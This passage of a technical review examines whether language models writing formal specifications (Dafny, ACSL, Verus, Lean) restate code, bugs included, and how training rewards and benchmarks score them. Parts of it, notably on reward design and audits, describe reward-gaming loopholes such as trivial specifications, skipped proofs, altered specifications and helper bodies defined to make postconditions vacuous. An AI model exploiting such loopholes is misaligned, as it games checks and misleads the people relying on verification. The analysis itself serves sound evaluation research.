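An answer gets nothing for a stage if it failed an earlier one. It gets 0 overall if it changes the code, contains an `assume` statement, or has a trivial specification such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without the rule against trivial specifications, `ensures true` would get 0.5, while a serious specification that failed to verify would get 0.2.

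The tests keep giving credit for a stronger specification after a comparison with a reference stops doing so. In one example, a method searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference requires only that a match exists if the result is true, and it rejects 2 of 8 altered outputs. A model trained with the subset reward also required the result to be true if the first item matches, which was already enough for full reward, and its specification rejected 5. The model trained on tests required the result to be true exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list, and its specification rejected all 8.

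On 232 longer programs outside the training data, the 7B version of *SpecRL* rejected 24.3% of altered outputs, compared with 18.2% for the model it started from and 17.6% for a version trained with the subset reward. It also nearly doubled the starting model's verification rate, to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute this increase to methods that call one another, since a vague specification for one method can make its callers impossible to verify. This is a good reason to want precise specifications of existing code, even when they restate it.

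They say that the tests measure completeness relative to the program and don't reveal intent that is missing from the code.

### What a restatement would score

Neither paper reports how its reward treats restatements of correct and buggy code, but the published rules are enough to work it out for the two versions of `Max`. This is an analysis rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that Dafny finds every proof that exists, that all test inputs are non-empty arrays, and that every specification has the same precondition.

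| Code | Postcondition | Verifies | Implies any reference the code satisfies | Score from the tests' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | m is the largest element | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Correct | `m == MaxRec(a)` | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Starts at 0 | m is the largest element | no | no | 0.2 |
| Starts at 0 | m is at least every element | yes | no | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Starts at 0 | `m == MaxRec0(a)` | yes | yes | 1.0 |

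For correct code, both rewards treat the restatement and the intent-level specification alike, as they must, because the two accept the same outputs.

A specification that restates the buggy code earns the full reward. It is the strongest postcondition, so it implies anything else that is true of the code, including any reference specification that Dafny has verified against that code. It also rejects every altered output, because these outputs are chosen to differ from what the code returns. For example, the buggy code returns 0 on [−3, −1]. If a test changes that output to −1, the specification is rewarded for rejecting the correct answer.

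The intent-level specification is the only one in the table that would expose the bug, but it scores lowest because verification fails and the tests never run. Even the weak specification in the fourth row scores higher. Huang and colleagues added their rule against trivial specifications because a serious attempt that fails verification can score below a useless one that passes. That rule doesn't help when the attempt fails because the code is wrong.

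Dafny won't find every proof. For example, proving that `m == MaxRec(a)` implies a reference written with quantifiers takes induction, so a recursive restatement could fail to earn the subset reward. The relational version of the faulty `Max`, with its giveaway condition `m == 0`, doesn't have that difficulty. If anything, the subset reward would push a model towards restatements that don't look like code, which are harder for a reader to spot.

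Like the scoring method that Lahiri describes, the tests can favour the specification of `Find` that requires the first matching index over the one that allows any matching index.

How much harm this does depends on how often the training code is buggy. When the code is correct, an intent-level specification loses no reward, and a model could in principle learn to write such specifications. The closest thing to a direct test is a small study in which Yan and colleagues gave their trained model six short programs with hidden assumptions or bugs. One was an `Abs` method that returned x in both branches. The model's specification required the result to be non-negative and equal to x or −x, so Dafny rejected the code. The same happened with a faulty two-number `Max`. Training hadn't stopped the model from basing specifications on what the method names suggest, although those two answers would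 have lost the verification reward during training.

The other four cases are less impressive. For a method whose whole body is `y := xs[0]`, the model wrote `ensures y == xs[0]`, which restates the code, and a useful precondition that the sequence not be empty. It did much the same for a division method. In a search example, the specification had an indexing mistake, and in the last case, the model wrote a weaker postcondition that the code satisfied.

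### Freezing the specification

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give their models a fixed specification instead of letting them write it. The models write the code and proof, or only the proof, over up to 20 turns with a live verifier. An audit extracts the specification from each submission and compares it with the original, clause by clause, to catch clauses that the model has added, dropped, weakened or strengthened. A separate check looks for assumptions and other ways of skipping a proof.

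The score starts from Ω, the weighted fraction of proof obligations that the program meets, which lies between 0 and 1. The environment counts the obligations before the model begins, so the model can't improve Ω by giving itself less to prove. The rest of the score works as follows:

- A complete proof with nothing altered adds 2.
- An altered specification subtracts 1.
- A skipped proof subtracts 3.

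A partial proof that keeps the original specification scores between 0 and 1, while a program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. In one logged episode, a model scored −0.6 for submitting an essentially empty program, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing to prove.

On held-out code generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, training raised a 35B model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. A run that rewarded only complete success reached 71.0%. Both runs used the same tasks, with the same opportunities to copy, so leaky specifications probably don't explain the whole gap between them. They could still account for part of the 93.5%.

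The audit closes off restatements, since the model no longer writes the specification, but not specification leakage. One of the held-out DafnyBench files includes this task:

```dafny
method square0(n: nat) returns (sqn: nat)
  ensures sqn == n*n
```

The body `{ sqn := n*n; }` satisfies the postcondition without changing it, so it should pass the audit. The file comes from an exercise about loops, and its comments describe the intended loop and its invariant, so even a model that writes the loop may have copied it from the prompt.

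The paper is less clear about helper functions, because it describes the preparation of these tasks in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers removed the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas. If function bodies stayed, a model could call a compiled helper just as Tan's model did. According to an appendix, function bodies were removed too. That would prevent the copying but might create a different loophole, because a model that fills in the body of `RemainingFarmArea` determines what the postcondition means. It could define the area as 0 and return 0. Ma and colleagues write that the audit compares signatures, clauses and type declarations, and they don't list function bodies among the things it protects.

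Two of their other results are harder to explain by copying. The model trained on Dafny also improved on Verus tasks, from 17.2% to 36.6%, even though a model working in Verus normally has to rewrite a specification function instead of calling it. The second result is on SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real problems in Python projects, where a model had to write a verified program describing the required behaviour and also repair the project itself. The share of held-out problems it fixed, measured by the projects' own tests, which it never saw, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Copying from the specification would pass those tests only if the specification described the right behaviour.

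## Given code, does a model specify what it does or what it should do?

Yan and colleagues' trained model based its specification of a faulty `Abs` on what `Abs` should do and its specification of a one-line method on what the code did, but six programs are too few to show when a model does one or the other. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, ran a larger version of the experiment on C programs. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for preconditions and postconditions in ACSL, the specification language of the C verifier Frama-C.

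### Fifty programs with planted bugs

The 50 programs fall into four groups. *Basic* has 20 standard exercises such as binary search and string reversal. *Famous* has 10 well-known but harder programs, including Kahan's summation algorithm, which reduces rounding errors when adding decimals. *Mirror* has 10 programs, mostly one or two lines long, which the researchers chose because their code is easy to copy into a specification. The researchers don't describe the remaining 10, called *Unique*.

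Each program came in four versions: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with placeholders for function names, and one with both changes. The model wrote three specifications of each version, about 600 in total. It identified the program's purpose in all but three, where the function names were gone and the bug had made the program look like a different but sensible one.

Noticing the bug was harder:

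| Group | Bugs noticed, real names | Bugs noticed, placeholder names |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Famous | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Mirror | 28 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Unique | 26 of 30 | 27 of 40 |

(The 40 is probably a misprint, since 10 programs with three answers each make 30.)

Removing the names made little difference, so the model must have recognised most programs from the code. Famous may have scored low because those programs are hard to specify at all. With Kahan's algorithm, the model identified the purpose immediately, then spent most of its reasoning on what could usefully be specified and little on whether the code was right.

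The Mirror group was supposed to show how closely the specifications follow the code. The paper reports how many of its bugs the model noticed, but not how many of its specifications copied the code.

### A palindrome checker that rejects palindromes

One Basic program checks whether a string reads the same in both directions by comparing the first character with the last, then moving inwards. In C, a string ends with a null character, which `strlen` doesn't count. For "aba", `strlen` returns 3, the letters are at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the null character is at position 3. The buggy version starts its right-hand position at `strlen(str)` instead of `strlen(str) - 1`, so it compares the first "a" with the null character and rejects the string.

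The same thing happens with every non-empty string. If the rest of the function is the usual loop, the function returns true only for the empty string, so its strongest postcondition describes a test for emptiness and has nothing to do with palindromes.

DeepSeek-R1 worked through "aba" in its reasoning, found the mistake and called the code incorrect. It then wrote that "we have to add annotations based on the code as given", and produced a specification that didn't match the program's purpose. Granberry and colleagues found a similar statement in every reasoning trace they examined.

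The prompt explains much of this. In it, the researchers asked for annotations that describe "the functional behavior of the program" and told the model not to edit the code. Documenting what the code does is a fair reading of that request. The researchers then changed the prompt to say the code might contain bugs and the specification should describe the intended behaviour. In the new trace, the model found the same mistake, guessed that the programmer had meant `strlen(str) - 1`, and concluded that "the annotations should reflect the intended behavior, not the actual code".

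The model detected the bug both times, but whether the specification reflected it depended on the prompt. With the first prompt, the warning appeared only in the reasoning, so anyone who keeps only the annotated file loses it.

### Two accounts of the same results

In their introduction, Granberry and colleagues write that models were "almost always able to identify bugs and target intended behavior". Their results are hard to reconcile with this claim. With real function names, the model noticed 110 of 150 bugs (73%), and they write in the results section that by default it specifies the code as written.

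The introduction would be more accurate if it described only the revised prompt, but it presents that prompt as a way of guiding the model further. The results section is more believable because it quotes the reasoning. Neither section gives a count of specifications that followed the code or the intent under either prompt, so the study doesn't show how often the model did either. The researchers judged the reasoning by reading it, and they acknowledge that expectations from an earlier version of the study could have influenced them. They also told the model not to write loop invariants, so most of the specifications for programs with loops couldn't have been checked with a verifier.

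### Adding test inputs

A second experiment in the same paper gave the model examples of the code's behavior from PathCrawler, a tool that chooses inputs to cover every path through a C function and records the outputs. One function, `TestShiftRT`, halves its argument `a`, rounding down to get h, and counts how many of five conditions hold: h ≥ −4, h ≤ 4, h > −2, h ≤ 0 and a = −1. Without examples, the model wrote a postcondition that added up the same five conditions in the same order as the code.

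Granberry and colleagues comment that a user might as well read the code. With PathCrawler's examples in the prompt, the model divided the inputs into cases. It stated them in terms of the halved value, but for `a` itself they come to this:

| a | Result |
|---|---|
| −9 or less | 2 |
| −8 to −3 | 3 |
| −2, 0 or 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 5 |
| 2 to 9 | 3 |
| 10 or more | 2 |

The two specifications are equivalent, so the second restates the code as much as the first does. The second is far better to show to a person, who could notice that −1 gets its own value and ask why. But PathCrawler gets its outputs by running the code, so if the code had been wrong, the examples would have been wrong too, and the model would have produced a table of wrong outputs.

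Examples can also mislead the model. Another function adds an extra full stop wherever a line begins with one. The only relevant example had such a full stop at the very start of the text, and the model's specification covered only that position. Reports from EVA, a Frama-C tool that looks for runtime errors, also misled the model on a program that classifies triangles. The model specified which side lengths belong to which class when it had no report, but with the report it wrote preconditions against overflow and required only that the result be 1, 2, 3 or 4.

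### Guessing the intent from the code

Asking for intent works well for a palindrome checker because everyone agrees on what a palindrome is. In another trace, DeepSeek-R1 recognised "the fast inverse square root algorithm, but modified". The modification could be a bug or a deliberate change, and nothing in the code shows which.

An article published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes asking Claude to specify Etcd, a distributed database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude instead produced something close to the specification in the original Raft paper, with very little particular to Etcd. In another test, on the coordination service ZooKeeper, the model's specification kept a server's old votes alongside its new one, as in many textbooks, but the real code overwrites the old vote.

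The researchers turned this into a benchmark of 11 systems. Leading models wrote specifications with nearly perfect syntax but averaged about 46% when those specifications were compared with recorded runs of the code. Coding agents that can explore the whole project did much better, and the researchers' own agent got a perfect score.

The task there was to describe the code, so giving the textbook answer was a mistake. When the task is to describe the intent, that answer is right for a standard exercise but wrong whenever the developers departed from it on purpose. A prompt for intent therefore replaces one kind of error with another, though the new kind is easier to discover because the specification does not match the code and verification fails.

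### Supplying the requirement as well

The model has less to infer about what the code should do if the prompt includes the request in English. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tested this on three newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning modes off. It used 1,403 C programs written by humans to solve programming-contest problems, of which 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. For the wrong programs, each model received the problem statement and the code, with no hint that the code was wrong, and wrote an ACSL specification for checking the code against the problem statement.

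Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the bug for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many answers weren't valid ACSL. Of the valid ones, 185 let a wrong program pass verification, and the researchers classified 111 of these as misled by the code and 74 as too weak.

The 111 can't include every restatement, because a specification counted as misled only if it verified. One that repeats a buggy loop but lacks a good enough invariant fails verification. The researchers put specifications that failed but still accepted most wrong outputs in a separate category of 368, and nobody has counted the restatements among them.

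The split between misled and weak specifications is also uncertain. The automatic classification ran the faulty programs with the specification's checks switched on. A verified postcondition can't fail on the code it describes, so under the published rules a pure restatement would seem to count as weak. But the researchers also inspected 150 specifications by hand and classified 48 as misled and 27 as weak, so misled specifications probably do outnumber weak ones.

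### Asking the callers

The rest of the program can also show what a function is for. Ding and colleagues' FM-Agent, the system whose caller-based specification exposed the compiler bug with `nullptr`, uses this idea. It works from the top of a program down, starting with the functions that no other function calls. A language model writes a specification for each function, then an *expected specification* for every function called by that one, recording what is true just before the call and what the code after the call needs. The model writes a called function's own specification only after specifying its callers.

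Code that calls the compiler's keyword function, `from_keyword`, needs it to tell keywords from ordinary names and doesn't rely on its faulty shortcut based on first letters. The callers presumably supplied the function's purpose, but probably not the word `nullptr`. FM-Agent also gives the model background knowledge, such as the C standard, and the better specification refers to the keywords of every standard from C89 to C23, so the list of keywords presumably came from the standard.

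A function with several callers gets a merged specification. If the callers' expectations are P₁, Q₁ and P₂, Q₂, the basic rule is

precondition: P₁ or P₂
postcondition: Q₁ and Q₂

Taken literally, this rule can produce a specification that no function can satisfy. Suppose one caller passes only positive numbers to a doubling function and needs a positive result, while another passes only negative numbers and needs a negative one. The merged specification allows both kinds of input and requires every result to be both positive and negative. Each postcondition should apply only to inputs that meet its own precondition. Ding and colleagues offer the rule as an illustration and leave the merging to a language model, which may not detect the conflict.

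Callers can share the error, too. For example, a program might run the faulty `Max` on a list of account balances and print "no account in credit" when the result is 0. A specification based on that caller, which depends on the bug, would probably include `m >= 0`, as the relational restatement of the faulty code does. Callers seem quite likely to share the error when one coding agent has written the whole program, since it can carry the same misunderstanding into every file.

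Other limits follow from the method:

- The functions at the top have no callers, so their specifications rest on background knowledge and their own code.
- Functions that call each other in a circle have to do without expectations from callers in the same circle.
- A caller reveals only the behaviour it uses, which can leave the specification weak.

The model also sees the function's own code throughout, so this design cannot guarantee Ding and colleagues' claim that FM-Agent "will not be misled by buggy implementations".

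FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four AI-written systems totaling 277,000 lines of code, including 339 in the compiler. A simplified version that wrote specifications from the code found only 57 in the compiler. That version also replaced FM-Agent's step-by-step reasoning with a single question to the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from basing specifications on the callers instead of the code.

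The bugs are fairly well supported, because FM-Agent reports one only after a test triggers it. When testing the compiler, it compares the results with those of GCC, an established compiler. If a system has no established counterpart, FM-Agent compares the results with its own specification, so an error in the specification could lead it to report a false bug.

### Hiding the code

The surest way to stop a model from copying code is not to show it the code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how seeing buggy code affects the unit tests that models write. A unit test checks the output for particular inputs, so a test that expects the buggy output restates what the code does for those inputs. They tested 11 language models on 318 Java methods with real bugs and known fixes. They call a test *misguided* if it passes on the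 buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and *effective* if it does the reverse.

When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided, compared with 0.46% when they were given the fixed code. Turning on reasoning raised the share of misguided tests from 3.55% to 4.14% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 3.22% to 3.92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning therefore does not generally prevent misguided tests, even though DeepSeek-R1 tends to spot bugs while it reasons. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a similar result, in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults instead of 25%.

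The researchers then had each model describe the method's intended behaviour in a docstring, a short comment in English. The model wrote it from the buggy code, with a warning that the code might be wrong. They varied what the model saw when it wrote the tests:

| Model sees | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Buggy methods caught, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Code and docstring | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
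| Docstring | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

(The figures are averages over the models. In every case the model also saw the method's signature and other parts of its class.)

Adding a docstring that described the intent to the buggy code hardly reduced the number of misguided tests, but replacing the code with the docstring did. Models that saw neither caught more buggy methods than models that saw only the code. The docstring still carried over some of the bugs, since models that saw only the docstring wrote more misguided tests than models that saw neither. Models that saw neither still expected the buggy behaviour in 1.62% of their tests, much like the person who writes `MaxRec0` from the English alone.

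In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) have models write formal specifications without seeing the function's body. In this task, called NL2Contract, the model sees the signature, the documentation and some of the surrounding file, and writes a precondition and postcondition in Python. Three models wrote 10 specifications for each of 164 short problems. Between 67% and 81% of these were *sound*, meaning that the checking tool CrossHair couldn't find a valid input on which the correct program violated the specification, or an invalid input that the specification allowed. But only 13% to 30% of the sound specifications were strict enough for CrossHair to reject every buggy variant it tried.

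Richter and Wehrheim also tested 31 real bugs in student-level programs. With each model's specifications, CrossHair found 14 of them. This is a good result, since it could confirm only 19 with the human-written reference specifications. One program was supposed to convert a 24-hour time into the angles of a clock's hands, but the programmer forgot about times after noon. GPT-5 wrote its specification from the signature and documentation, and CrossHair reported a violation at exactly 12:00. Richter and Wehrheim didn't repeat the experiment with the code visible, so their results show that hiding the code can work, but not how much it helped.

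A specification written from documentation repeats any mistakes in it. For a function that approximates square roots, the documentation required an error below a given limit, while the reference code also allowed an error equal to the limit. CrossHair reported the difference, but a person has to decide which of the two is wrong.

### What the code is still needed for

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured how much worse a model's postconditions are when it can't see the code, using 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. They count a set of postconditions as complete if the existing code satisfies it in tests and every deliberately altered version in the benchmark violates it.

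| Model | Code only | Comments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 17.7% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 23.7% |

Both models gave over a third fewer complete answers when the code was hidden, and adding comments to visible code made almost no difference. One method is documented as removing repeated and trailing underscores. Claude, which saw only the documentation, also required that the result not begin with an underscore, which the code doesn't guarantee.

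This benchmark treats the existing code as correct, so it can't show what hiding the code protects against. A specification that restates the code can get full marks, and one that exposed a real bug in any of the 420 methods would be counted as a mistake.

The contest programs show a different cost. On the correct ones, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* compares three kinds of prompt by how many specifications verified. Combining the three models gives these rates:

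| Program | Code only | Requirement and code | Requirement and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 61% | 60% | 54% |
| Branches but no loops | 62% | 54% | 32% |
| Single loops | 18% | 13% | 1% |
| Nested loops | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Hiding the code from the model makes little difference for the simplest programs. When programs have loops, the model almost always fails without the code, mainly because it can't write an invariant for a loop it hasn't seen. These failures are therefore little evidence of whether the postconditions were any good.

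The high rates for code alone aren't evidence of good specifications either. One problem asks for the number of cells at stage n of a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows at each stage by adding every neighbouring cell. The code returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the same formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it wrote a recursion that starts at 1 and adds 4(n − 1) cells at stage n. The recursion and the formula are equivalent, but proving this takes induction, and Frama-C failed to do it. Here the recursion follows the problem's description and the short formula restates the code, the opposite of `Max`.

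The postcondition should be written without seeing the code, but the invariants can't be, which suggests writing the two at different times. The researchers tried a two-stage method close to this, in which the model first works out the expected conditions from the requirement alone, then sees the code and writes the full specification. Across the three models, this raised the number of successes on wrong programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Further rounds of revision, guided by Frama-C's output and a second model acting as judge, brought the total to 799, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the revisions than without them.

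In that method, the model can still change the postcondition after it has seen the code. A stricter version would freeze the precondition and postcondition after the first stage, as Ma and colleagues do in training, and let the model add only invariants and other proof steps. The postcondition would still be wrong whenever the model misread the request, but a bug in the code could no longer change it.

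## How often do language models write restatements?

Nobody seems to have published how often language models write restatements. To measure this, researchers would have to collect specifications that models wrote with the code in view and count how many repeat that code. Existing studies count other things, such as specifications that differ from an expert's. Tan's filter, which rejected about half of the vericoding tasks, and GPT-5's 23-point drop on VERINA don't provide the rate either, because both involve code copied from the specification.

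### Three specifications in 110

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, come closest to a direct count. They took 110 Dafny programs with expert specifications and stripped out the specifications, invariants and other proof material. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to write it all back from the code, a comment in English and some tests. With Dafny's error messages to guide them, the two models together solved 108 programs within eight attempts. The researchers then compared the generated preconditions and postconditions with the expert's by hand, using Claude's first attempt for the two unsolved programs:

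| Compared with the expert's specification | Programs |
|---|---|
| **Logically equivalent** | **106** |
| Same wording | 12 |
| Same structure, different names | 11 |
| Different expressions, similar complexity | 68 |
| More complex | 8 |
| Less complex | 2 |
| Less declarative (closer to the implementation) | 3 |
| More declarative (closer to the English) | 2 |
| **Not equivalent** | **4** |
| Stronger postcondition than the English asks for | 1 |
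| Weaker precondition than the English asks for | 3 |

The three "less declarative" specifications are the most likely to be restatements. The paper prints one of them, for the task of counting the distinct values in a sorted array. The expert's postcondition requires the result to equal the size of the set of elements. Claude instead defined a recursive function. If the sequence has at most one element, the function returns its length. Otherwise, it counts the distinct values in everything before the last element, then adds 1 if the last element differs from the one before it.

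Comparing neighbours only works because the array is sorted. For [1, 2, 1] the function gives 3, although the array has two distinct values. The precondition excludes unsorted arrays, so the two specifications are equivalent, but a reader has to work out why comparing neighbours is enough.

Other rows could include restatements too. The researchers gave each program one label, so a long recursive definition that follows the loop might be labeled "more complex". A "less complex" specification could be a short formula copied from the code, like the one for the growing diamond. The 23 specifications with the expert's wording or structure restate the code if the expert's do, and the dataset includes Fibonacci numbers, where restating the code is hard to avoid. The row of 68 is the hardest to interpret, because "similar complexity" doesn't indicate how closely either version follows the loop.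 Only the two "more declarative" specifications are unlikely to be restatements.

All four non-equivalent specifications match the code where they differ from the English. One is for a linear search whose comment allows any matching index, but Claude's specification requires the first, which is the one the loop returns. The other three have preconditions that are too weak. For one of them, the comment requires a non-empty array, but the code also works on an empty one, and the specification allows it. A model could also omit a precondition by oversight, but if all four came from the code, the count of restatements rises from 3 to 7 of the 110, or 6.4%.

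Several features of the experiment probably kept the number low. The researchers told the models to prefer quantifiers to recursion where possible, although they also told them to match the direction of any recursion to the loop, which makes the remaining cases look more like the code. When both models' answers verified, the researchers kept the shorter one, and they later deleted everything the proof didn't need. Restatements often need an extra function, so this selection works against them.

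The paper also gives no rule for separating "less declarative" from "more complex" and no measure of agreement between raters. Even if the 110 programs were a random sample of a larger population, 3 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8%.

### What VerusEval's checks let through

VerusEval has far more specifications but doesn't look for copying. Wang and colleagues generated 13,716 files for 762 tasks and scored 7,081 that Verus had accepted. Of these, 2,995 (42.3%) passed three checks without a flag. An accurate restatement of correct code, with a suitable precondition, would fare as follows:

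| Check | What it flags | Restatement of correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Triviality | A precondition that no input satisfies, or a postcondition that every output satisfies | Passes |
| Test cases | Right outputs rejected, wrong outputs or invalid inputs accepted | Passes |
| Comparison with the reference | An implication between the two specifications that Verus fails to prove | Passes if the two are equivalent and Verus finds the proofs |

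The 42.3% could therefore contain any number of restatements. So could the 53.5% that at least one check flagged, since a recursive specification may fail the comparison only because Verus can't find an induction. The remaining files had at least one incomplete check. Comparing each specification's wording with the code, as Wang and colleagues did with the reference, would have roughly indicated copying, but they didn't try that.

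A language model scored each specification in two ways, with 1 meaning fully consistent. For the first score, it read the whole generated file and inferred the intended behaviour from the code. For the second, it compared the specification with the reference. Accepted files averaged 0.930 on the first score and 0.778 on the second.

The first score probably favours restatements. A judge that reads the faulty `Max` could conclude that the function is meant to return 0 when every element is negative. It would then give `m == MaxRec0(a, a.Length)` full marks and mark down a specification that requires the largest element. The gap between the scores is consistent with many specifications following the code, but faulty references would also produce a gap. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious-looking references and found likely defects in 36. They treat both scores as descriptive and never flag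 a file because of them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, train models to write Lean specifications of programming problems. One of their checks uses a judge to decide whether a postcondition describes correct outputs or just restates a solution algorithm. During training, a specification that fails this check gets a reward of 0.1, lower than the 0.2 for one that fails its tests.

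The training records group answers by the first check they fail, so they could yield a rate of some kind. But the models never see an implementation when they write a specification, so the judge checks for any algorithm, not for a restatement of particular code. It might well reject `r == InsertionSort(s)` even as the specification of a merge sort, which it doesn't restate.

### Accepted without a postcondition

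In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme figures. They reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. On two harder sets of problems, about 90% had none.

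A missing postcondition is equivalent to `ensures true`, the weakest possible specification, while a restatement can be fully precise. Dafny accepts both, but a restatement is harder for a reader to notice than a missing postcondition because it looks like a finished specification.

The prompt probably caused most of these omissions. Its example, copied from the original system, has a method with no postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements, each giving the result for one test. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so they prove nothing about the method. The model wrote programs with the same structure. Vempaty and colleagues call the prompt only a plausible explanation because they didn't test another prompt.

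Only 86 of the accepted HumanEval programs had a postcondition, so at most 5.3% could contain a restated one. This figure is weak evidence of how often Claude tends to restate code, because the prompt left it almost no opportunity to do so.

By the paper's stricter count, only 1.9% of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a function or predicate defined in a separate specification file. This count is easy to misread here because a postcondition such as `m == MaxRec(a, a.Length)` would pass the test if `MaxRec` were in that file, while the intent-level specification of `Max` would fail because its quantifiers are written directly in the `ensures` lines. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reject meaningful postconditions and accept empty ones.

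Their own system always passes the test because it discards anything that fails. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. A bad specification is an obvious possible cause of each failure, though translation errors or faulty tests could also be responsible. One agent writes the specification and a later one writes the code, so a mistake in both is more likely to be a shared misreading or specification leakage than a restatement.

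### Properties that repeat a definition

Hillel Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, describes something similar in Alloy and TLA+, two languages for modelling the design of a system and checking properties of the model. His Alloy example comes from a project for sharing data about security threats. The model says that a snapshot of data may be imported if the policy allows unsigned imports or if the snapshot is signed. It then gives two properties to check:

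- If the policy forbids unsigned imports and the snapshot is unsigned, it can't be imported.
- If the snapshot is signed, it can be imported.

Both properties follow from the definition by elementary logic, so they hold however badly the definition suits the project. The definition has a gap because nothing connects a snapshot's true-or-false field, `signed`, to its separate set of signatures. A snapshot marked as signed but with no signatures can therefore be imported, and the second property even requires this. The file lacks a line it needs to compile, so it seems nobody has run the check.

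In the TLA+ example, when the model detects a malicious payload, it sets a flag and the decision to "block" in the same step. The property is that the decision is "block" whenever the flag is set. This could catch a later edit that changes one variable but not the other, but Wayne says the real value of such models is in checking subtler properties, which fail because of timing or bad behaviour several steps apart.

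Wayne sees this problem in "almost every" AI-written specification he comes across. His observation deserves some weight because he works with clients on specification languages, but he gives no sample or count. He also gives a counterexample in which a model wrote a much more demanding property for a storage system: a read must never return an older version than one already committed. The engineer involved was an expert, and the system already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne can't tell whether the engineer's expertise or the existing specification made the difference.

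### What the rate would depend on

A single percentage for "language models" would mean little, because several things could change it a great deal. The study of faulty contest programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gives some idea of how much the task and the model matter. Here are its 111 misled specifications, which verified because they followed the wrong code, as a share of the specifications with valid syntax:

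| Program | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 17 of 67 | 7 of 71 | 11 of 72 | 17% |
| Branches but no loops | 21 of 107 | 9 of 113 | 11 of 105 | 13% |
| Single loops | 8 of 202 | 11 of 336 | 14 of 233 | 4% |
| Nested loops | 2 of 114 | 0 of 207 | 0 of 103 | 0.5% |

A specification had to verify to count as misled, and loops make verification harder, which probably explains most of the decline. Models may also copy less when the code has loops. GPT-5.5 has the lowest overall rate, at 3.7%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Its true rate could be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify 303 of its 727 valid specifications.

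The task also affects what a specification has to look like. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write Python postconditions from descriptions of 40 tasks. The researchers also wrote a correct postcondition for each task, and 17 of the 40 contain an explicit loop or recursion. Anyone counting procedural specifications on tasks like these will find many, even though the models were given no code to restate.

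The prompt matters at least as much. By default, DeepSeek-R1 wrote specifications that described what buggy code actually did. When the prompt asked for the intended behaviour, it specified that instead. The prompt used by Faria and colleagues discouraged recursion, and the one in the *Verified but Vacuous* example discouraged postconditions altogether.

The language probably affects the rate too, though no study isolates its effect. In Lean, a theorem can mention the program itself, so a model can restate code by repeating one expression, while in Verus it has to write a separate specification function.

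### A study that would measure it

The study could use several hundred tasks and give each model four versions of every prompt: the request alone, with correct code, with different correct code, and with code that has a planted bug. The models would write only preconditions and postconditions, so a missing invariant couldn't keep a restatement from being detected.

Planted bugs make part of the labelling mechanical. For each bug, the researchers choose an input on which the code is wrong and ask whether the specification accepts the code's output, and whether it accepts the right one. For the faulty `Max` and the array [−3, −1], the results would be:

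| Postcondition | Accepts 0 (the code's answer) | Accepts −1 (the right answer) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| m is the largest element | no | yes | follows the request |
| m is at least every element | yes | yes | weak |
| `m == MaxRec0(a, a.Length)` | yes | no | follows the bug |
| m is the smallest element | no | no | wrong in another way |

The second question distinguishes a restatement from a weak specification. The contest study used only runs of the faulty programs, so it never checked its specifications against the right answer on an input where the program failed. That check would also catch the relational version of the faulty `Max`, which has no recursion for a reader to notice.

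Some specifications will follow the bug by coincidence. Prasetya and colleagues illustrate one kind of error with an invented postcondition for a maximum that wrongly requires a non-negative result. A model could write that postcondition without seeing any code. The prompts without code show how often this happens. If 12% of specifications follow the bug when the model sees the buggy code and 2% do when it sees no code, seeing the code accounts for about 10 percentage points.

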